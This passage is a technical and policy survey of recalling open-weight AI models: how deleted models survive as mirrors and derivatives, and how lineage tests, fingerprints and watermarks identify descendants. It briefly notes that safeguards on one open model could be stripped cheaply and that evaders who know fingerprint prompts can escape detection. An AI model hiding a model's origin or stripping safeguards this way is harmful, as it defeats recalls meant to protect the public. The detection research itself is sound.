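These values are invented, and a real family wouldn't stop growing when its developer deleted the original, because people could keep building on a mirror or an existing fine-tune. Still, the curve suggests that a few weeks' delay would add far more models to the family during the steep part than before or after it.

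Deleting the original should slow the growth most if people keep building on it directly, and less if they move on to its descendants. Wei and colleagues measured this for 29,286 models that had both a parent and descendants of their own. For each one they looked at the models that appeared in the next 90 days. They counted those built on the model but not its parent ($X$), those built on the parent but not the model ($Z$), and those built on both ($Y$). Their index is essentially

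$$\frac{X-Z}{X+Y+Z},$$

which is 1 if everyone moves to the newer model and −1 if everyone stays with its parent. The average was −0.53, with a large cluster near −1.

So developers seem to keep building on the parent. But the index exaggerates this, because $Z$ includes at least all the model's new siblings and, if those links count as descent, everything built on the parent's other children too. If a popular parent gains 100 other children in those 90 days, a fine-tune needs more than 100 of its own to score above zero. The Granite tree also shows that a family can grow mainly through one or two fine-tunes. The result gives a developer a reason to start with the original model's page, but not to skip the pages of its descendants.

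Cebrian found that among models that work with both images and text, one parent, a model for reading documents, accounted for 28% of the recorded fine-tuning links, and the top three parents accounted for 49%. About 60% of these models had no recorded parent, even though developers often build them around an existing language model. If that language model were recalled, a search of the records would miss the ones with no recorded parent.

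### Chinese models in American products

In the year to August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads of new models on Hugging Face, and American organisations had 15.8%. A year later, Clément Delangue, the platform's chief executive, put the Chinese share over the previous year at 41%, the largest of any country (Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*).

The Chinese share has probably risen, but not necessarily by that much, because the two figures measure different things. The earlier figure covers only models less than a year old and removes repeated downloads. It also credits a download to whoever uploaded the file, so a quantised Qwen model from lmstudio-community doesn't count as Chinese.

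In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that such use was already widespread and often hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

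According to Smalley, the chairmen warned that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the chairmen say this about foreign technology in general, and their main example is network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen fear that AI will follow the same course. But about models specifically, they write that replacing derivatives "can take months of work" and that tracing them is far harder than locating equipment.

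Replacing Huawei's equipment meant sending people to physical sites, whereas a company that knows which model it uses can switch to another from its offices. But a company may not know which model it uses. As the chairmen point out, a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", and the makers of those products don't have to disclose where the model came from. Labels showing a model's country of origin don't solve this, because they can hide the earlier models it was derived from, according to *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026), which reports on research by Cisco.

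Speed also matters for security. The chairmen write that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (another name for Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, nearly as well as an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They estimate that removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A company does no harm by using such a model to count stock during the months it takes to replace it, but an attacker could get the file from any place that still offers it for download.

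### What download counts miss

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open models, says the adoption of open models is "inherently hard" to measure because users can run them on any suitable machine. If a company downloads a model once, Hugging Face counts one download, whether the company then copies the model to a thousand servers or leaves it unused on a backup drive.

People also get models from ModelScope, a large hosting platform run by Alibaba, and from GitHub, Kaggle and developers' own websites. BitTorrent has no central download count, and handing a colleague a hard drive leaves no public record.

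Other errors make the counts too high. Some widely used software automatically downloads old models for routine tests, though nobody otherwise uses them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* therefore counts at most one download per user per day and, for much of the analysis, ignores models more than a year old. These limits make sense for studying popularity, but a recall would have to include old models.

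The study includes only models that were still public when its researchers collected the data, so it omits models that developers had already deleted, along with their download histories. This is its most awkward gap for the history of recalls, and anyone tracing that history has to piece together what happened to the deleted models case by case.

### A leak: LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

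Meta asked websites to remove copies of LLaMA and sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading it. These requests removed some of the easiest ways to get the model, but BitTorrent users were already sharing the files directly with each other. In March a programmer released software that could run quantised versions of LLaMA on a laptop, and fine-tunes soon followed.

The makers of Vicuna, a well-known fine-tune of LLaMA, tried to respect Meta's terms. They published only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, so that users would need a copy of LLaMA to reconstruct the model. This would have limited who could use Vicuna if Meta had still controlled who had LLaMA, but after the leak anyone could get a copy.

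In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, that most companies could use commercially. It was legal to use and performed better, which probably did more to get people to stop using the leaked model than the takedown requests had.

### Developers who changed their minds

A team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024 and took it down about a day later. The team said it had forgotten to test the models for toxic output, which Microsoft required before release. It promised to finish the test and put the models back.

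By then, within a day of release, people had copied the weights of two of the models, including the most popular one. They re-uploaded them to Hugging Face and made quantised copies, and commercial services began selling access to the larger one. The Apache 2.0 licence, under which Microsoft had published the models, allows anyone to redistribute them, so this was permitted, and the copied models no longer depended on Microsoft to stay available.

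Microsoft had a similar experience with VibeVoice, a model that turns text into realistic speech and can produce long conversations between several voices. It published the model in late August 2025 and disabled the project's GitHub page on 5 September. Microsoft said in a notice that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The larger version also disappeared from Microsoft's Hugging Face page. Users had already saved the code and weights, which came with the permissive MIT licence, and volunteers went on maintaining their own fork.

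The VibeVoice case is closer to a safety recall than the WizardLM-2 case, because Microsoft was responding to actual misuse. Microsoft removed the official download and ended its support, but anyone already misusing the model on their own computer could continue.

### Copies that replaced the original

The best data on what happens after a model is deleted are about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway published in October 2022. It became one of the most widely used image models. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in the dataset used to train it and recommended that sites stop distributing versions without safeguards where possible.

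Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024, along with its other models there, and didn't publicly explain why. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until someone changed the address. Other users put up copies, including one described on its page as a mirror with no connection to Runway.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* lists these copies among the most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The original, a 2022 image generator that has since been deleted, was too old to qualify, but a re-upload counts as a new model. A copy called stable-diffusion-v1-5 had 2.4% of downloads in this group, and another, stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive, had 1.1%. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, the most popular new model of the year, which had 2.8%.

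Many of these downloads were probably automatic, because so much existing software depends on the model. The copies appeared so quickly for the same reason, since someone will replace a file that thousands of programs rely on, whatever they think of the reasons for deleting it.

In a less famous case, Ritch wanted to rerun a published test that included MPT-7B, a language model from MosaicML. The model was no longer on Hugging Face, so Ritch used a mirror under another account. Ritch mentions the switch in one sentence of the paper and gives no reason for the removal. A deletion may delay a user who knows what to look for by only a few minutes.

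### Removing the website but not the weights

In late October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its Gemma model had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models. Google said it had never meant Gemma to be a consumer tool for answering factual questions, and that developers could still use the model through its programming interface.

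Gemma is an open-weight model. Google left the weights online, and nobody who had downloaded them was affected. Closing the web page suited the problem Google was trying to solve, because members of the public are much more likely to ask a question on a website than to install a model and run it, but it would have been no use against a dangerous ability. News reports that a company has "pulled" a model can therefore describe anything from closing a web page to deleting every official copy.

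### When the platform acts

A developer can delete only its own pages, but a hosting platform can also remove mirrors and derivatives, whoever uploaded them. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits, among other things, malware and sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows, and the company can restrict or disable pages that break it.

Hugging Face pulled GPT-4chan in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had made it by fine-tuning an open-weight language model on years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He then let the model post there automatically. After an outcry from other researchers, Hugging Face first limited access to the model and then disabled downloads. A copy remained available from the Internet Archive.

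A ban in May 2025 affected many more models. Civitai, the main site for sharing adapters and other add-ons for image generators, banned those that depict real people after pressure from its payment processors. Shortly before the ban, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had counted nearly 35,000 publicly available models for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times.

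Some users saved the banned models and moved them to other sites. In July the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. If the two counts are comparable, about one in seven had reappeared on another major platform within two months. More were probably on smaller sites or private drives. Even so, finding a model of a particular person would have been much harder than before the ban, which is a real gain against this kind of abuse. Civitai's experience also shows that a payment company can help control the spread of models, even though it has no copies of them and doesn't control who downloads them.

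Hugging Face could do more than Civitai if it decided to help with a recall. For each large file, it records a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, so it can find exact copies under any name. It can also follow declared links from a base model to its derivatives, contact the main repackaging accounts and refuse new uploads of the same files. But a changed file has a different checksum, and most models have no recorded parent. Hugging Face also has a commercial reason to be cautious because its whole business, as Stan notes, is hosting open models. If developers and users thought it removed popular models too readily, they could move to a competitor, and a platform in another country might not cooperate with the recall.

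### Availability, convenience and visibility

None of these removals made a popular model unavailable to someone determined to get it. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 survived its removal after nearly two years online, and copies of WizardLM-2 survived even though it was withdrawn after about a day. Withdrawing WizardLM-2 early may still have reduced the number of copies and derivatives, but there is no reliable count of either.

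The record of pulled models probably overstates how often removal fails. Popular models are copied more, so they are the most likely to survive, and they are also the most likely to make the news. An obscure model may disappear for good when its only page is taken down, without anyone writing about it. A dangerous model with a large following would be more likely to survive, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

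These cases also weren't serious attempts at a recall. Runway and Microsoft took down their own pages, but there is no sign that they tried to get every other copy removed, and their licences allowed people to share the models. A recall would need the developer, the repackagers and all the big platforms to act on the same day and keep blocking new copies, which nobody has publicly tried. Such an effort should work better than a deletion by one company, though it still couldn't reach files on private machines.

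The removals did make models harder to find and use, though how much depended on who was looking. Ritch could replace MPT-7B with a mirror in minutes, but a teenager who wants a deepfake of a classmate may give up after a failed search. The drop after Civitai's ban is some of the better evidence for Bengio and colleagues' view of platform takedowns.

Removing a model can also put users at risk, because people who still want it have to get it from strangers, who may have altered it or hidden malicious code in the file. Deleting the whole page also takes away the one place where users might look for news from the developer. The developer could instead remove only the weights and leave a notice that explains how to check whether a copy is affected and which model to use as a replacement. Microsoft left a notice on VibeVoice's page, whereas people who followed an old link to Stable Diffusion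 1.5 found only an error message.

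## Whether descendants can be identified from their weights

Checksums can't identify a changed copy of a recalled model, so Hugging Face has to rely on what uploaders declare. About 70% of its models name no parent, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences. Some of these have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but Ritch notes that most open language models derive from others.

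Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, give a lower figure for the gap, reporting that over 60% of models have no documented parent. They took that figure from *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), which used it for models with no documentation page. Many documentation pages must also leave the parent field empty, since Laufer and colleagues found a page for 67% of models.

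People sometimes name the wrong parent for a model. Ritch checked 101 declared parents and found two models that looked unrelated to the parents they named. Several others were much closer to a different relative than to their declared parent. Eight of these named the chat version of a small Qwen model, but their weights almost exactly matched the base version.

A recall therefore needs a *lineage test*, a statistical test of whether one model descends from another.

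### How a lineage test works

Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they share a design and give similar answers. But a fine-tune's weights stay close to its parent's. The parent's weights therefore contain a *fingerprint*, a measurable trait that a model already has and that its derivatives tend to keep.

Bin Adil and Aamir's free tool, modelDNA, starts by downloading a sample of a model's weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the sample is 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes. The tool takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix (a table of weights). The blocks' positions depend only on the matrix's layer, role and size, so the tool always compares weights from the same places in two models of the same shape.

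The tool then measures how widely the weights vary in each layer. If layer $\ell$ has $n$ sampled weights $w_{\ell i}$ with mean $\bar w_\ell$, their spread is the standard deviation

$$\sigma_\ell = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_{\ell i}-\bar w_\ell)^2}.$$

The tool plots the spread of each model's weights from the first layer to the last, then calculates the correlation between the two models' curves. Related models usually score above 0.9 and unrelated ones between 0.3 and 0.7. The gap is narrow, probably because the spread changes with depth in similar ways in many models.

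Comparing the weights directly gives a much clearer answer. If $x$ and $y$ are the samples from the two models, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

The cosine similarity of two lists of weights is 1 if one list is a scaled copy of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two independent lists of $n$ random numbers centred on zero, it typically differs from 0 by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.0014 for half a million weights.

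The tool also compares singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches space in different directions. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use a standard theorem to explain why these barely change under fine-tuning. If fine-tuning adds $\Delta M$ to a matrix $M$, each singular value $s_i$ obeys

$$|s_i(M+\Delta M)-s_i(M)| \le \lVert \Delta M\rVert,$$

where $\lVert \Delta M\rVert$ is the most that the added part can stretch anything. If a singular value is 50 and the added part stretches nothing by more than 0.5, the new value must lie between 49.5 and 50.5.

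Together with a comparison of some smaller sets of weights, this gives four scores $m_1,\dots,m_4$, which the tool turns into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1m_1+b_2m_2+b_3m_3+b_4m_4)}}.$$

Bin Adil and Aamir set the numbers $b_0,\dots,b_4$ using artificial examples. The tool reports a relationship if $p$ is at least 0.90 and labels the result suggestive if $p$ is between 0.50 and 0.90.

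One test used a copy of Mistral-7B, a language model from a French company, that someone had quantised to roughly 4 bits per weight. The cosine similarity of the copy's weights was 0.998 with the original's and 0.003 with those of an unrelated model of the same shape. If the rounding errors from quantisation are unrelated to the weights, and their typical size is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weights' typical size, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. A value of 0.998 then means that the errors are about 6% of the size of the weights, and errors of that size hardly affect the match.

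Bin Adil and Aamir ran a broader test on 13 models whose parents are known from their publishers' documents. The tool picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time and reported no relationship for any of 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. But the tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, because it can't yet line up models with different numbers of layers.

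### What is in a merge

Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents. If $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are samples from the possible parents and $y$ is the sample from the merge, then

$$y\approx \alpha_1x_1+\dots+\alpha_kx_k,\qquad \alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_k=1.$$

modelDNA finds the proportions $\alpha_i$ by least squares, which means choosing the ones that make the sum of the squared differences between the two sides as small as possible.

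Requiring the proportions to add up to one makes the method work. People usually merge fine-tunes of the same base model, and these are so alike (their cosine is 0.99 or more) that many different mixtures would otherwise fit almost equally well. With the requirement, the tool can subtract the base model $x_0$ from everything:

$$y-x_0\approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x_i-x_0).$$

Subtracting the base model's weights from a merged model's weights leaves only the changes that each fine-tune made, which are usually easy to tell apart. For example, suppose each model has just two weights, and the base is (1.00, 2.00), fine-tune A is (1.10, 2.00), fine-tune B is (1.00, 2.20) and the merge is (1.06, 2.08). Subtracting the base leaves (0.10, 0) for A, (0, 0.20) for B and (0.06, 0.08) for the merge, so the merge must be 60% A and 40% B.

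The method can also recover the proportions of real merges. The maker of Monarch-7B published the proportions of its three parent models as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, an ordinary fine-tune can look slightly like a merge by chance, so the tool classifies a model as a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. For Monarch-7B the mixture removed 22%, so the tool labelled the result ambiguous.

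The tool's estimate also depends on which candidate parents are included. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of another model, AlphaMonarch-7B, the tool attributed 44% of the mixture to a grandparent. In a recall, the most important candidate is already known, because it is the recalled model, but the tool would still need the other likely parents to get the proportions right. Even correct proportions wouldn't show whether the merged model kept the dangerous ability.

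### Models of different shapes

Ritch's test, Spanner, can compare models with different numbers of layers, layer sizes and vocabularies. It describes each layer by its effect on the tokens that both models share, which puts the two models in the same terms. It then measures how far the two sets of layer descriptions overlap. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the numbers of independent descriptions in each model and $O$ is the overlap, the distance between the models is the angle

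$$D=\arccos\!\left(\frac{O}{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}\right).$$

Identical models have a distance of 0, and the maximum is $\pi/2$, or about 1.571. Suppose someone removes four layers from a 28-layer model and changes nothing else. The overlap is 24, so $D$ should be $\arccos(24/\sqrt{28\times 24})$, or 0.388, and that is what Ritch measured. Other changes gave these distances:

| Relationship | Distance |
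|---|---:|
| 8-bit quantised copy | 0.020 |
| Fine-tune and parent (median of 59 pairs) | 0.141 |
| Merge and parent (median of 32) | 0.146 |
| 4-bit quantised copy | 0.258 |
| Parent and model after long further training (median of 9) | 1.441 |
| Unrelated models from different developers (median of 2,625) | 1.568 |

Ordinary fine-tunes and merges are easy to recognise from their weights. But if a developer trains a descendant for long enough, its weights can become almost as different from its parent's as an unrelated model's are. Few people can afford that much training, though a company or government could.

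To compare tests, researchers often set each test's threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, then count how many related pairs it finds. Spanner found 98.8% of 83 parent–child pairs when the unrelated pairs came from different developers, and 94.0% when they also included models from the same developer. In the first comparison, it missed only Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by cutting down a larger Llama model and then distilling. Spanner measures the same distance between two models in both directions, so it can't show which is the parent, although release dates will often settle that.

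Weight comparison has one complete blind spot, since a distilled student has none of its teacher's weights.

Some other tests feed the same text into two models and compare their *activations*, the numbers that their layers produce. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on seven model families, counting any score of 0.5 or more as a match. Cosine similarity of weights found 91.7% of related pairs and flagged none of the 588 unrelated ones. REEF, a well-known activation test, found every related pair but also flagged all 672 unrelated pairs. Two other activation tests wrongly flagged 98% and 71% of unrelated pairs.

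A higher threshold would make REEF more accurate, but its scores for related and unrelated models overlap, so no threshold would separate them completely. Models that learn from similar data seem to develop similar activations, even when different developers train them. Tang and colleagues' own method measures how the activations change from layer to layer, and it made no errors in the same comparison. Zhang, Xu and Zheng also found that REEF flags many unrelated models. A platform that used such a test to enforce a recall could remove models unrelated to the recalled one.

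### Testing a model by its answers

A company can run a recalled model on its own servers under a new name and never publish the weights, so outsiders can test only the model's answers.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) identifies related models by their shared mistakes. The method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. The suspect model is then asked each question four times, with the four options in a different order each time, to measure how often it gives the same wrong answer. In one example, a chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B chose the original's answer on 39 of 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10, as many as random guessing would produce. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of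 1%.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a test that uses about 300 specially constructed prompts. Each prompt makes the original model slightly more likely to start its answer with one randomly chosen word than with another, and derivatives tend to keep these biases. If unrelated models agree with the original on an average share $\mu$ of the prompts, with standard deviation $\sigma$, a suspect model counts as a descendant when its agreement is at least $\mu+z\sigma$, where a higher $z$ makes the test stricter. Hu and colleagues tried this on about 700 fine-tunes and quantised copies of five base models. Using only the text of the answers, LLMPrint identified 87–96% of the fine-tunes and 81–98% of the quantised copies, depending on the base model, with a false-positive rate of at most 1.5%.

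When Zhang, Safronov and Martin reran LLMPrint on their own set of models, it found only 7% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. They suspect this was because the prompt formats differed. They had built many of the fingerprints by giving the original model plain text, but tested many of the suspected descendants through a chat format, which adds text around each prompt. When they used plain text throughout, the best competing method found 82% of related pairs and Stemma found 90%. Someone investigating a company's chatbot can't choose the format, so the test with mixed formats is probably closer to the conditions of a real recall.

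Unrelated models can also give similar answers. Ritch found that PhyloLM, an older output test, tends to place unrelated models from the same company closer together than models from different companies, because models from the same company behave alike. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using Stemma as the only basis for enforcement. In a recall, it may be most useful for helping a regulator decide which companies to ask for their models' weights.

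### Watermarks in the weights

A *watermark* is a signal that a developer adds to a model in order to recognise it later. With open weights, the signal has to be in the weights themselves, because users can switch off separate software that watermarks the model's text. Casper and colleagues describe some methods that add a faint pattern of noise to the weights and others that teach the model an unusual behaviour.

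*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) studied a watermark that appears in everything a model writes. At each step a secret key marks a quarter of the vocabulary as green, and the model learns to favour green tokens. An ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green ones, and a watermarked text noticeably more. Before any changes to a watermarked Llama model, the detector recognised about 98% of its texts, with a false-positive rate of 1%. After fine-tuning on mathematics or German, it recognised only 15–25% of texts similar to the fine-tuning data and 28–40% of others.

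A weakened watermark can still be useful, because those rates are for single texts and an investigator who can question a model can collect 100 of them. An unrelated model would set off the detector about once, while a model whose weakened watermark shows up in 15% of texts would set it off about 15 times. That difference is easily enough to tell the two models apart if false alarms are independent from one text to the next.

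Merging a watermarked model with another model damages the watermark more, particularly when the other model has none. To help the watermark survive merging, Scharff and colleagues mixed the watermarked model with its unmarked original at every step of training and trained the mixture to keep the watermark. This raised the detection rate by an average of 25 percentage points for one common merging method.

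Quantisation seems to matter less. Casper and colleagues list it among the changes that can erase a watermark, but *OpenStamp* (2026) reports tests in which detection stayed high after quantisation to 8 or 4 bits.

Developers can only watermark a model before they release it, and Casper and colleagues found no mention of a watermark for any of the 16 models they surveyed. Recalling a model that is already public will therefore usually depend on fingerprints.

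### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A lineage test published in 2025 led to a dispute, and there was no agreed way to judge the test. Huawei released the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub suggesting that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group had compared the spread of the two models' attention weights (the part of a model that relates tokens to one another) layer by layer and found a correlation of 0.927. It described the method in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). The group also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese business site TMTPost.

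Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

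Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the 0.927 figure for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models. No neutral party repeated the calculation, and the dispute was never settled. The copyright notice is weak evidence, because a company can reuse another's code without reusing its weights. The correlation is more suspicious, since it is well above the usual range for unrelated models, but even the low end of that range is high, and the measure reduces each layer to a single number. It justified running other tests. If Alibaba had been recalling Qwen2.5-14B at the time, Hugging Face would have had to decide whether 0.927 was enough to take down a rival company's model.

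### Searching a whole platform

Comparing every model on Hugging Face with every other would take

$$\frac{3{,}265{,}679\times 3{,}265{,}678}{2}\approx 5.3\text{ trillion}$$

tests. Casper and colleagues conclude that mapping the whole platform isn't feasible with current methods. But a recall only has to compare each model with the recalled one, which takes 3.27 million tests. If the recalled model generates text, the search can begin with the 441,895 models that carry the text-generation label.

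That is affordable. Ritch estimates that Spanner can process 1,000 models with 8 billion weights each for $30, not counting downloads. At that rate, all 441,895 would cost about $13,000. The platform would then have to check new uploads as they arrived. It might also compare models with the recalled model's known descendants, to catch those that have changed too much to be matched to the original.

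False accusations are a bigger problem than cost. modelDNA made no errors on 107 unrelated pairs, but a test with a small error rate could easily do the same by luck. If the true false-positive rate is $p$ and the pairs are independent, the chance of no errors is $(1-p)^{107}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/107}\approx 0.028,$$

so the result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.8%. Among 441,895 text models, nearly all of them unrelated to the recalled one, that would mean some 12,000 false accusations.

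The true number could be far lower, since no unrelated pair scored above 0.66 and the threshold is 0.90. But the 107 pairs reuse the same few models, so they provide less evidence than 107 independent pairs would. Bin Adil and Aamir would need about 130,000 independent unrelated pairs, with no errors, to show with the same confidence that a search would produce no more than ten false accusations.

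Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms when real descendants are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the text models descend from the recalled one, and a test performs as well as Spanner did on its easier comparison, finding 98.8% of descendants with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 988 real descendants and about 4,400 unrelated models, so more than four out of five flagged models would be unrelated to the recalled one.

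The obvious remedy is to check every model the search flags with a different kind of test. If the second test also wrongly flags 1%, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, only about 44 of the 4,400 false matches remain. The errors might well overlap, because an unusual model could trigger a false match in both tests, but a few hundred cases would be few enough for people to examine by hand and for uploaders to answer.

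How much evidence of descent to require depends on what happens to a flagged model. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake their tool can make, so they set its thresholds to make one unlikely. That suits plagiarism disputes, but in the recall of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, missing a descendant might be worse. A platform could pause downloads on fairly weak evidence if it promised a quick review, and delete a model only on strong evidence.

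### When someone hides a model's origin

Nearly all of these figures come from models whose makers weren't trying to hide anything. Someone who wants to disguise a model's origin can sometimes do it. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that researchers have defeated fingerprints that others had thought robust, and Ritch hasn't tested Spanner against deliberate evasion. A lineage test will therefore work best on models from hobbyists and companies who never filled in the parent field. It is much less dependable against someone who knows the model is dangerous and wants to keep distributing it.

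Zhang, Xu and Zheng warn that an accuser can also cheat on some tests by choosing inputs that make unrelated models look related. A company could do this to get a competitor's model included in a recall, so a neutral party should run the test.

Whoever runs the search has to decide how much of the method to reveal. Hu and colleagues found that people who knew LLMPrint's exact prompts could escape detection completely, but nearly all models remained detectable when the evader knew only the general method. This is a good reason to keep the prompts secret. However, Bin Adil and Aamir publish everything about modelDNA so that anyone can check a verdict, and that kind of check was badly needed in the Pangu dispute. One compromise would be to keep the prompts secret during the search and show them to an independent expert if an uploader appeals.

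## Whether distilled models can be identified

A lineage test compares two models' weights, and a distilled student has none of its teacher's weights. Many developers start from an existing open-weight model, so the student's weights often come from that model instead. If Hugging Face ran Spanner on Qwable-v1, one of the hobbyists' students of Claude Fable 5, the test should correctly identify the Alibaba model that Qwable-v1 started from, but that wouldn't help find Fable 5's descendants.

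Evidence that one model was distilled from another has to come from what the student model learned. Similar answers from the student and the teacher prove little, since models from different developers learn from much of the same text. A developer needs to find something the student could have learned from only one teacher, and the best candidate so far is a watermark in the teacher's text.

### How a text watermark works

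The best-known method uses green lists, like the watermark that Scharff and colleagues trained into a model's weights. For a hosted model, the developer can leave the weights alone and put the watermark in the software that picks each token:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to mark a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as green. The list looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes with every new token.
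2. It raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount $\delta$, which multiplies the odds of a green token by $e^\delta$.
3. It picks the next token at random according to the new odds.

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the next token would normally have a 25% chance of being green. With $\delta=1$, that chance rises to about 48%.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the green lists from the text and count the green tokens. If a text has $T$ tokens and $G$ of them are green, the z-score measures how far the count is above what chance would produce:

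$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}.$$

An unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 50 green ones. If a text of that length has 80, then $z = 30/6.12 = 4.9$. The p-value, which is the probability that an unmarked text would have at least that many green tokens, is about two in a million. With 8 green tokens out of 20, the share is the same but the p-value is about 0.1, so short texts provide little evidence.

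Green lists slightly change what the model writes. Other methods keep the model's probabilities and replace only the random numbers it uses to choose between tokens. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a watermark of this kind from Meta. The key and the last few tokens give each candidate token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token a probability $p_v$, the software picks the token with the highest value of

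$$R_v^{1/p_v}.$$

Suppose the model is choosing between "overcast", which has a probability of 0.6, and "grey", which has a probability of 0.4. The key assigns them the numbers 0.5 and 0.7. Each number is raised to the power of one divided by the word's probability, which gives $0.5^{1/0.6}\approx 0.32$ for "overcast" and $0.7^{1/0.4}\approx 0.41$ for "grey". The model writes "grey" because its value is higher. The key gives different numbers after different words, and over many sentences the model picks "grey" 40% of the time, as it would without the key.

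The chosen tokens tend to have high values of $R$, so the detector adds up $-\ln(1-R)$ over the text. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, and marked text scores higher. Readers don't seem to notice the mark. In 6,000 comparisons of marked and unmarked answers in five languages, 79% were ties, and the rest split almost evenly.

### How the mark reaches a student

A student model learns to predict its teacher's next token, so it also learns part of the pattern that the watermark key produced in the teacher's text. After certain words, the student becomes slightly more likely to pick the token that the watermark made more likely. Researchers call this trace *radioactivity*. The student's developer can't see it without the key and may not know it is there.

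The trace is much fainter than the original watermark, so a tester needs a lot of text. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious formula for the p-value. If a tester checks the student's next token after $n$ different passages and a share $g$ of those tokens is green, then

$$p=e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose a student picks green tokens 27% of the time, while an unrelated model would pick them 25% of the time. The p-value is 0.45 after 1,000 passages, which is no evidence of distillation, but falls to 0.0003 after 10,000.

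A tester who has the student's weights can calculate the exact probability of a green token after each passage. Someone who can only send the student questions has to count the green tokens in its answers, which is noisier. Testing is easiest with both the weights and the text the student trained on. A company that kept records of its model's answers might have that text. At each point in the text, the tester can then ask the student for the next token and check whether the key favours it.

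Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal under these easy conditions. They had a teacher with 14 billion weights answer 5,000 maths problems, then trained a student with 3 billion weights on the 2,352 solutions that were correct, well formed and able to teach it something new. They did the same with two other watermarks and with unmarked text. All three watermarks left a clear trace. TextSeal's p-value was $3.7\times10^{-110}$, so chance can't plausibly explain the trace. The TextSeal student's score on a school maths test rose from 64.5% to 79.9%, while the student trained on unmarked text reached 75.5%, so the watermark didn't make the solutions worse for training.

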